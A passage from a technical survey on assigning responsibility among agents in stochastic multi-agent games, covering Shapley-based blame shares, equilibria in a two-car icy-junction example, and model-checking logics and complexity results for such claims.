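Car 2 is indifferent, apparently by coincidence, but car 1 would gain about 4.8 points by always braking instead of braking 42 per cent of the time. The reported strategies would also make a crash about 50 per cent likely, compared with 20 per cent when the cars ignore responsibility. In the actual equilibrium for L = 10, car 1 brakes and car 2 drives on, as they do without a penalty.

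### What each car believes about the other

In an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best reply to what the others actually do. Agents that try to reach an equilibrium by reasoning therefore need correct beliefs about each other. If car 2 knows car 1's payoffs and knows that car 1 will choose whatever is best for itself, it can easily work out that car 1 will brake. But car 1 may have different priorities, a fault or a human driver. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) notes that, according to most evidence, people do not play their Nash strategies.

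Suppose car 2 believes that car 1 brakes with probability q. It then brakes only if L is greater than

(1.6 + 0.32q)/(0.24 − 0.16q).

The table compares this critical weight with the one we would get by replacing the Shapley share with the drop in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure.

| Car 2's belief that car 1 brakes (q) | Expected Shapley share if car 2 drives on | Critical L | Drop | Critical L using the drop |
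|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 6.67 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 11 | 0.24 | 7.33 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 24 | 0.08 | 24 |

Either way, a car that expects no help from the other will brake under a much smaller penalty. The drop responds more strongly to the belief than the Shapley share does, because the Shapley share gives half its weight to the case in which car 1 does its best, even if car 2 is sure that car 1 won't.

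Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full measure also reduces blame when the alternative would have given the agent less reward. Using it as the penalty would double-count the reward lost by braking, once as a loss and once as an excuse for not braking. With N = 10, the critical weight for q = 1 would rise from 24 to 30.

A mistaken belief can make the junction safer or more dangerous. Let L be 15, and suppose car 1 always brakes. If car 2 knows this, it drives on, and the chance of a crash is 0.2. If it wrongly thinks that car 1 brakes only half the time, it brakes, and the chance falls to 0.12. The mistake lowers car 2's utility from 1.6 to 0.88.

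Suppose instead that a fault makes car 1 brake only half the time, but car 2 is sure that car 1 always brakes. Car 2 drives on, and the chance of a crash is 0.6. If car 2 had known about the fault, it would have braked, and the chance would have been 0.36.

Car 2 also misjudges its own responsibility in this case. It expects a share of 0.08 but bears 0.16, because the share depends on car 1's actual strategy, not on what car 2 believed. A designer who wanted to excuse reasonable mistakes would have to calculate the share from the beliefs car 2 ought to have had.

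### When there is no equilibrium

Games with finitely many actions always have a Nash equilibrium if agents care only about expected reward, because expected reward is linear in an agent's own probabilities. Subtracting a penalty for responsibility can remove this guarantee.

Mu and Najib argue that their utility function is quasi-concave, meaning it never dips between two higher points as an agent shifts probability from one action to another. They claim that this holds whenever the outcome is that something happens, or never happens, within the time limit. They reason that an agent can do as well as possible on such outcomes without randomising, and infer that the outcome's probability is linear in each strategy. But the existence of a best strategy that doesn't randomise doesn't determine the utility of strategies that do.

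Linearity can fail when an agent returns to the same state. A memoryless strategy uses the same probability on every visit, so an agent that skips with probability x will skip twice in a row with probability x². The expected reward in Mu and colleagues' two-round example contains such squared terms.

Linearity can also fail in a single round. A group's value is the lowest probability of the outcome that the agents outside it could achieve, and the strategy that achieves this minimum may change as the group's strategy changes. This does not happen at the junction, because braking is always the best way for the other car to prevent a crash.

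Suppose two cars reach a fork in the road and each takes the left or right branch. Car 1 saves fuel by driving in Car 2's slipstream, so it gets 1 point if both take the same branch. Car 2 gets 1 point if they take different branches. A designer wants to avoid congestion, so they penalise each car for its share of responsibility for both ending up on the same branch.

If car 1 goes left with probability x, car 2 can best avoid it by taking the branch car 1 is less likely to choose. The value of the group containing only car 1 is therefore the smaller of x and 1 − x. This is 0 if car 1 always takes the same branch and rises to 1/2 if it tosses a coin. Car 1's share of responsibility has a matching bump around x = 1/2, so its utility dips there.

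With no penalty, the only equilibrium is for both cars to toss fair coins. When L is 1 and both toss coins, each has an expected reward of 1/2 and a share of 1/4, so its utility is 0.25. If car 1 instead picks a branch and sticks to it, its expected reward is still 1/2 but its share falls to 0, so its utility rises to 0.5. The same is true of car 2, so neither car is willing to toss a coin. But if car 1 is certain to go left, car 2 will go right, and then car 1 will want to go right as well. This cycle never ends, so there is no equilibrium.

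The same thing happens for every L between 0 and 2. When L is small, the coin tosses are nearly stable, since neither car can gain more than L/4 by changing its strategy. Once L reaches 2, the penalty cancels car 1's reward for following car 2, and taking different branches becomes an equilibrium.

*The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* (Mavronicolas and Monien, 2015) studies a similar problem, in which players minimise their expected cost plus a penalty for risk, such as the variance of the cost. This penalty can also make randomising unattractive and leave a game without an equilibrium. For several such penalties, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is strongly NP-hard, even with two players. The proofs do not cover penalties for responsibility, but they are a reason to check that an equilibrium exists before trying to compute it.

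### Shifting responsibility instead of reducing harm

When car 1 stops tossing a coin at the fork and car 2 does not, they are still 50 per cent likely to take the same branch. Car 1's share of responsibility falls from 1/4 to 0, and car 2's rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Car 1 has passed its responsibility to car 2 without making congestion any less likely. One possible defence of this result is that car 1 has become predictable, so car 2 could now easily avoid it.

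That defence is weaker if car 2 goes left with probability 0.6.

| Car 1's strategy | Chance that both take the same branch | Car 1's share | Car 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Always goes left | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Always goes right | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Car 1 makes congestion more likely by going left, yet lowers its own share of the responsibility. With L = 1, it prefers going left to both other strategies. Without the penalty, it would gain 0.1 by going left instead of tossing a coin, and the penalty raises this gain to 0.3.

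Performance monotonicity would rule this out. The Shapley value lacks this property, but the marginal contribution method of Triantafyllou and colleagues has it. Their method would assign car 1 a responsibility of 0.1 for tossing a coin, 0.2 for going left and 0 for going right. In a game with a single decision, this penalty is also linear in the agent's own probabilities, so an equilibrium always exists.

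Marginal contribution gives agents no reason to fix a problem that none of them can fix alone, such as three cars with perfect brakes all driving into a junction. Under the Shapley value, each car can reduce its share of responsibility from 1/3 to 0 by braking, so all three driving on is not an equilibrium if L is large enough. If two cars brake, the third can cross without a crash and has a share of 0, so even a very large L gives it no reason to brake.

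An agent that weighs Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility against reward can do better by planning to repeat an offence. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* describes an assassin who can poison a victim's water more than once. If the assassin's policy is to poison the water only at the first opportunity, the degree of responsibility for the death is 1. The degree falls to 1/2 if the policy is to poison it every time, because two of the assassin's actions would then have to change to save the victim. The paper's own measure does not count the agent's other actions, so the degree is 1 under both policies.

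Neither problem arises when the cars decide whether to brake at the icy junction. If either car brakes, a crash becomes less likely and neither car's share of the responsibility rises.

### Who sets the weight

Mu and Najib introduce L as a coefficient and set it to 10 in their example without explaining why. The number is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. If we doubled all the payoffs at the junction, the critical weight would double from 24 to 48.

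One principled choice is to set L to the harm a crash does to others. Car 1 loses 3 points in a crash, so L would be 3, and car 2 would drive on. This is also best for the two cars together, as their combined expected reward is 5.2 if car 2 drives on and 3.52 if it brakes. Setting L above 24 makes sense only if a crash does far more damage than the payoffs include, for instance to passengers or bystanders. In that case the designer might do better to correct the payoffs, or at least say what the extra weight stands for.

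Mu and colleagues suggest treating the way an agent combines reward and responsibility as a norm imposed on it, and the penalty as a sanction for violating that norm. The weight on responsibility then need not come from the agent's own preferences, just as a legislator sets a fine without asking drivers how much they mind paying it. But a norm that forbids driving on applies to every car, whereas under any fixed weight a car with enough to gain will still drive on. If car 2 gained 4 points by not braking instead of 2, the critical weight would rise from 24 to 49.

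*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit on harm to set the weight. Its agents learn by trial and error and share a limit on some harm, such as safety violations. The weight rises while the harm is over the limit and falls while it is under. At the junction, a regulator could set the maximum chance of a crash at 0.15. The weight would then have to settle at 24, the only value at which car 2 is willing to brake with probability 0.625. Someone still has to choose the limit, but it is easier to debate what chance of a crash is acceptable than how to weigh responsibility against reward.

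Cao and colleagues also divide the penalty among the agents. In their example, two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package. Equal penalties leave both robots waiting, but giving a larger share to the robot without an urgent package makes it yield. Their system learns the shares by simulating a few rounds of training and checking which shares lead to the highest total reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, changing the shares moves the agents from one equilibrium to another while every cost that was at its limit stays there. The neural networks in their experiments do not meet these conditions.

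The learned shares gave the highest average total reward in all four tasks. In one task, three buildings had to stay comfortable without drawing too much electricity at once. The learned shares improved the total comfort score from −16,870 under equal shares to −14,510, and excess electricity use stayed just under its limit. In one run examined in detail, two buildings that had been overcooling received larger shares, cooled less and became more comfortable.

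The improvement in comfort was averaged over only three training runs and depended on the settings. Halving the speed at which the shares changed lowered the score to −20,670, worse than with equal shares. In a driving task with four cars, the learned shares reduced safety violations from 1.017 to 0.890 per thousand steps, below the limit of 1. In an inventory task with 400 agents, every method exceeded one of the two limits.

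Cao and colleagues use "responsibility" differently from Mu and Najib. They assign larger shares wherever this raises the total reward, while Mu and Najib base an agent's share on how its strategy affected the outcome. The robot without an urgent package bears more of the penalty because it loses less by waiting. It has done nothing wrong, so its share is closer to a duty to give way than to blame for a collision.

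## Checking responsibility claims by algorithm

We can work out shares and equilibria at the junction by hand, but for a game with thousands of states we need a program to decide whether a claim such as "car 2's share of the responsibility for a crash is at most 0.3" is true. Model checking does this by testing whether a formal model of the game satisfies a formula that expresses the claim. The formulas here belong to extensions of probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic (PATL), a logic for describing what groups of agents can bring about and with what probability.

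### Evaluating a formula from the inside out

A PATL formula can contain other PATL formulas. For example,

⟨2⟩ P≥0.4 [ next ⟨1⟩ P≥0.8 [ next not crash ] ]

means that car 2 has a strategy that makes the inner formula true in the next state with probability at least 0.4, whatever car 1 does. The inner formula means that car 1 can likewise keep the game out of the "crash" state in the following step with probability at least 0.8. A program evaluates the smallest parts first:

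1. "Not crash" is true in the start state and in "pass".
2. For each state, the program finds the highest probability of "not crash" that car 1 can guarantee for the next step. At the start this is 0.8, because car 1 can brake and the worst car 2 can do is drive on. It is 1 in "pass" and 0 in "crash", so the inner formula is true in the start state and in "pass".
3. The program then does the same for car 2, with those two states as the target. By braking at the start, car 2 guarantees 0.4 even if car 1 drives on, so the whole formula is true there.

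Once the program has marked the states where a part is true, it can treat that part as a simple label. Most of the computation goes into finding the guaranteed probabilities. Each car has a single best action here, but in other games an agent may have to randomise. The program then has to solve a small game in every state for every step up to the deadline.

### What the responsibility operators add

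Mu and colleagues' language, PATL+R, adds operators for expected reward and for the degrees of active and passive responsibility. Mu and Najib's language, PATL-SR, has operators for reward and for an agent's Shapley share. If neither car brakes, the claim that a car's share for a crash in the next step is at most 0.3 is true for car 2, whose share is 0.24, and false for car 1, whose share is 0.64.

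With the probability operator, ⟨1, 2⟩ P≤0.12 [next crash] means that the cars have some strategies that keep the chance of a crash at or below 0.12. The new operators instead describe shares under one particular strategy profile, which the user has to supply. If we join the two kinds of statement with "and", they need not refer to the same behaviour. The first can be true because both cars could brake, while the second describes what happens when neither does.

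For the same reason, neither language can directly express that car 2 has a strategy that keeps its share at 0. Car 2 does have one, because it can always brake. PATL-SR also calculates every share from the start of the game, so, unlike PATL+R, it cannot describe responsibility as seen from a later state.

### One group at a time

To calculate an agent's share, Mu and Najib's algorithm goes through every group J that does not include the agent:

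1. Fix the strategies of J and the agent, and leave everyone else free. The agents who are still free all want to avoid the outcome, so we can treat them as one decision-maker facing chance. Models of this kind are called Markov decision processes, and there are standard methods for finding the lowest probability of the outcome in them.
2. Free the agent as well, so that only J's strategies are fixed, and find the lowest probability again.
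3. Subtract the second result from the first, multiply by |J|!(n − |J| − 1)!/n!, where n is the number of agents, and add this to the running total.

The printed algorithm leaves out the second factorial sign in the weight. With two agents, this changes one of the two weights from 1/2 to 0. A program that followed the algorithm literally would give car 1 a share of 0.24 instead of 0.64, and car 2 a share of 0.04 instead of 0.24. The paper's original definition of the share has the correct formula.

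With 20 agents, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 groups for each agent, and each group requires two minimisations. If each minimisation took a millisecond, one agent's share would take about 17 minutes with 20 agents, 12 days with 30, and about 35 years with 40. The million or so values computed for one agent are enough for all 20, but only if the program can store them.

The number of groups matters less if the model is written out in full. If 20 agents each choose between two actions in the same state, the transition table for that state alone has over a million rows, so a million groups is not many relative to the size of the model. The number of groups is the main obstacle when agents take turns, or when the model is given as a short description instead of a full table.

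An approximate answer may also be good enough. The Shapley value is an average over orders, so a program can estimate it by sampling orders at random. With 1,000 samples, estimating one agent's share takes 2,000 minimisations, and the standard error is at most 0.016 because the amount an agent adds is always between 0 and 1.

The algorithms for PATL+R go through the possible histories, sort them into lists by whether the outcome happens and who kept to the plan, and divide the total probability of one list by that of another. Mu and colleagues state that the algorithms need only polynomial memory, but the lists can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, two agents with two actions each can produce over a million sequences of joint actions in ten steps. A program could avoid this growth by adding up the probabilities as it goes instead of storing the histories.

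### Leaving the strategies open

Ordinary model checking evaluates a share for one strategy profile. To find equilibria, both papers use parametric model checking, which keeps the probabilities of the agents' actions as variables. A single calculation then covers every profile. At the junction, the result is the formula for the crash probability, (1 − 0.8x₁)(1 − 0.4x₂).

The expressions become more complicated when an agent can return to the same state. Suppose that a car has stalled in the middle of the junction, and a lorry will hit it unless it gets clear within two steps. If it accelerates gently, it gets clear with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays where it is. If it accelerates hard, it gets clear with probability 0.5 and otherwise digs its wheels in and cannot move again. A car that accelerates hard with probability y at each attempt gets clear with probability

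(0.4 + 0.1y)(1.6 − 0.6y).

This contains y², and more attempts would add higher powers.

Finding an equilibrium at the junction then means finding real numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 such that neither car would get a higher utility by always braking or by never braking. Each condition is a polynomial inequality. Deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a list of such conditions is a problem called the existential theory of the reals. John Canny showed in 1988 that a program can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, and both papers rely on this result for their theorems about equilibria.

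Comparing a strategy only with the two extremes is enough if the agent's utility is linear in its own probabilities. The stalled car and the earlier fork example show that it can be nonlinear. We then have to require that no other probability would be better, which turns "there are numbers such that" into "there are numbers such that, for all other numbers". Algorithms can still decide such problems, but Canny's result for the simpler kind no longer applies. The published proofs therefore do not establish the bound for every game the papers consider.

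### What the PSPACE results promise

Both papers conclude that their problems are in PSPACE, which means that the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The running time can still grow exponentially, as it may when a program goes through every group of agents. PSPACE membership sets only an upper limit, so it does not show that a problem is hard. Mu and colleagues write that checking PATL+R is no more difficult than checking rPATL, an existing logic with rewards but no responsibility, by which they mean that the same upper limit applies to both.

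The results assume that agents use memoryless strategies, that every outcome has a deadline, that everyone sees the current state, and that the transition probabilities are known exactly. The first two assumptions do not fit together well. For example, the stalled car does best by accelerating gently first and hard if that fails, which leaves a 0.3 chance of being hit, but the best memoryless strategy is to accelerate gently both times, which leaves a 0.36 chance.

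This also affects responsibility. Suppose the car accelerates hard at once, so that the chance of being hit is 0.5. Mu and Najib's definition compares this with the best memoryless strategy and gives the car a responsibility of 0.14. But they suggest calculating the minimum by value iteration, which works backwards from the deadline and can choose a different action at each step, giving a responsibility of 0.2. Either answer may be reasonable, but the definition and the algorithm should agree. We could make them agree by including the number of remaining steps in the state, though this would make the model larger.

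The complexity results for other approaches are hard to compare directly. De Giacomo and colleagues anticipate responsibility in finite-trace temporal logic by constructing strategies, which can take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. This is much worse than PSPACE, but the formulas can describe more complicated goals without a fixed deadline, and the strategies can depend on everything that has happened.

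In Gladyshev and colleagues' logic of risk, each operator concerns only the present state, states one step away, or states that an agent cannot tell apart. A program can therefore evaluate a written-out formula in time polynomial in the sizes of the formula and the model. But both can be very large, because the formula needs a clause for every smaller group and the model has to be a tree. With four joint actions at every step and two possible results for each, the tree has about a billion end states after ten steps.

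### When agents cannot see everything

Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies*, study PATL for agents that cannot tell some states apart. Earlier work had shown that if agents can remember everything they have observed, model checking is undecidable even with a single agent, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every model and formula. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore restrict the group whose abilities they examine to memoryless, uniform strategies.

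If these strategies must also be deterministic, there are finitely many of them, and a program can guess one and check it. This does not work when agents can randomise, which they often need to do. In one of Belardinelli and colleagues' examples, Ann and Bob guard a forest against an attacker. Each is in charge of two zones and can cover only one at a time. If each always covers the same zone, the attacker can learn which zones are unguarded. They can avoid this by each tossing a fair coin every time to choose a zone, so that whichever zone the attacker chooses is guarded half the time.

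Belardinelli and colleagues handle randomised strategies by translating the question into one about real numbers. The group's action probabilities are unknowns, and equations make each agent's probabilities equal in states that the agent can't tell apart. The question is then whether some choice of these probabilities achieves the goal whatever probabilities the other agents choose. This puts the problem in EXPTIME, meaning it can be solved in exponential time. If the group includes every agent, there are no other agents' probabilities to consider, and the problem is in PSPACE. The exact difficulty of the general problem is still unknown.

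These bounds hold whether a strategy has to work only from the actual state or from every state the agents consider possible. The second requirement avoids blaming someone for failing to guess a safe's code, and adopting it does not worsen the known worst-case bound.

PATL has no responsibility operators, and adding Mu and Najib's responsibility share would make the calculation harder. When the program fixes a group's strategies, the remaining agents could use only what they can see to avoid the outcome, so we could no longer treat them as a single decision-maker who sees everything. A closely related problem is NP-hard even for one agent. PATL also attaches no probabilities to uncertainty about the current state, so it cannot express that car 1 is 90 per cent sure that car 2 has gone.

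### Beliefs that change along the way

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) includes probabilistic beliefs in its logic, PRTL. The logic describes how agents' beliefs change as they observe what happens, and has operators for goals, intentions and trust. One agent's trust in another depends on the probability it assigns to the other being able or willing to do something. To calculate that probability, the first agent needs a probability distribution over the other's possible goals and intentions.

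In one example game, Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the $15 into $40 and can either give her half or keep everything. If both care only about money, there is an equilibrium in which Alice doesn't invest and Bob would keep everything if she did. But if Alice thinks it likely that Bob intends to share, she has a good reason to invest. Similarly, car 1 at the icy junction could have a belief about whether car 2 is trying to save time or avoid a crash, and revise it as car 2 approaches.

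PRTL is undecidable in general. Huang and colleagues prove this using probabilistic automata, machines that read a sequence of letters and move between states with probabilities that depend on each letter. No algorithm can always decide whether some sequence gives such a machine at least a certain chance of ending in one of its final states. They build a system in which an agent sees the letters but not the machine's state. After each sequence, the agent's belief that the machine is in a final state equals the chance of that happening. An algorithm that could decide whether the agent could ever become, say, 90 per cent sure would therefore solve the undecidable problem about automata.

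The proof uses a single agent with only one action and fixed goals and intentions. The difficulty comes entirely from the agent's belief, which can take infinitely many values as observations accumulate. For a small model, it may still be easy to tell whether car 1 could ever become 90 per cent sure that car 2 has gone, but no method can answer such questions for every model.

Limiting how far ahead a formula can look makes the problem decidable. One fragment of PRTL excludes the unrestricted operators "until" and "always" but allows "until" with a deadline. It also sets a fixed limit on how deeply beliefs about beliefs can be nested. Its complexity lies between PSPACE and EXPTIME. The algorithm stores everything the agents have observed in the state, so that it can calculate their beliefs from the state alone. If two agents can each make two different observations at every step, the record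 for each step has five possible values, which are the four combinations of observations and a blank for a step that has not happened yet. Ten steps can then multiply the number of states by 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. Huang and colleagues also identify restrictions under which the problem becomes tractable.

PRTL has no operator for responsibility. Many questions about responsibility have deadlines, such as who will be to blame for a crash in the next few seconds, so restricting formulas to those with a time limit might not be a great loss.

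### Transition probabilities known only within a range

Nobody would know that a car slides with probability exactly 0.2, so *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) lets each transition probability lie anywhere within a given range. It treats the uncertainty as an additional player, called nature, who chooses the probabilities that are worst for the agents. When two agents have opposite goals, nature joins the one trying to make the guarantee fail. When they have separate goals and we want an equilibrium, nature tries to minimise their combined utility.

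He and Parker added their method to PRISM-games, an existing model checker for stochastic games, and tested it on a laptop-class processor with 16 GB of memory. The table shows some of the results. Aloha is a protocol for sharing a communication channel, and in the robot benchmark, two robots have to reach their goals without crashing.

| Benchmark | States | Time with exact probabilities | Time with ranges |
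|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, opposite goals | 20,450 | 3.9 s | 7.2 s |
| Aloha, opposite goals | 2,237,981 | 4,670 s | 4,261 s |
| Robots, equilibrium | 20,450 | 8.6 s | 2,896 s |
| Aloha, equilibrium | 413,035 | 4.0 s | 3,306 s |

When agents had opposite goals, using ranges at most roughly doubled the running time. In the largest Aloha model, it reduced the time because the calculation converged in fewer rounds. But finding equilibria with ranges took more than 800 times as long in the last row. The number of actions usually affected the time more than the number of states did.

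Small uncertainties can have a large effect over several steps. In the first robot benchmark, one robot could guarantee a 0.52 probability of reaching its goal in time without a crash. The guaranteed probability fell to 0.42 when He and Parker allowed the transition probabilities to vary by 0.01 in either direction.

A robust equilibrium must remain an equilibrium for every set of probabilities within the ranges, and sometimes there isn't one. He and Parker's algorithm found none in one version of the robot benchmark. The same thing can happen at the icy junction when agents weigh responsibility against reward. Suppose we know each car's chance of sliding only to within 0.05. If car 1 brakes, car 2 raises the chance of a crash by between 0.05 and 0.11 by driving on. The penalty weight above which car 2 prefers to brake could then be anywhere from about 17 to 37. For any weight in between,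 braking is best under some of the possible probabilities and driving on is best under others, so there is no robust equilibrium.

Extending He and Parker's method to responsibility would require care, because it lets the probabilities for each joint action be chosen separately. With the same uncertainty about sliding, the chance of a crash is between 0.08 and 0.16 if both cars brake, and between 0.15 and 0.25 if only car 1 does. The method could use 0.16 for the first and 0.15 for the second, which would mean that car 2 made a crash more likely by braking. This is impossible on a real road, because car 1 has the same chance of sliding in both cases. Choosing the probabilities separately may be harmless when we want a cautious estimate of the chance of a crash, but responsibility depends on comparing what would happen under different actions in the same conditions.

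The probabilities that make a crash most likely may also differ from those that give a car the largest share of the blame. Worse brakes on car 2 make a crash more likely if both cars brake, but they reduce car 2's share of the blame if it drives on. A tool would therefore have to find the range of possible shares directly.

### What has been built and tested

The papers by Mu and colleagues and by Mu and Najib give algorithms and worked examples, but no implementation or experiments. Running the definitions on the junction example would probably have exposed the mistakes in the published equilibrium. Parker and colleagues' planning method also lacks a full implementation.

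Researchers have tested some other methods. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated their ways of dividing blame, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin applied theirs to errors in reading X-rays, and Cao and colleagues trained agents with learned shares of a penalty. The software by He and Parker is the most general of these tools for checking games, but it has no responsibility operators.

A basic tool for calculating Mu and Najib's shares should not be very hard to build. Each value needed is the lowest probability of an outcome in a Markov decision process, which existing model checkers can calculate. For the junction, a short script would make four such calculations and combine the results. The script could also quickly search for counterexamples like the trolley case by checking the published properties on thousands of small random games.

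The script could take an agent's initial beliefs into account by following Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame as expected responsibility. Suppose car 1 is 90 per cent sure that car 2 has gone, expects it to drive on if it is still there, and also drives on. Car 1's share of responsibility is 0 if car 2 has gone and 0.64 if it has not, so its expected share is 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064. The script would need one set of calculations for each situation the agent considers possible. If car 1 can also watch the road and change its mind before it reaches the junction, the script must track what car 1 has seen, as the algorithm for the bounded fragment of PRTL does, and repeat the calculation for each belief car 1 might have when it chooses.
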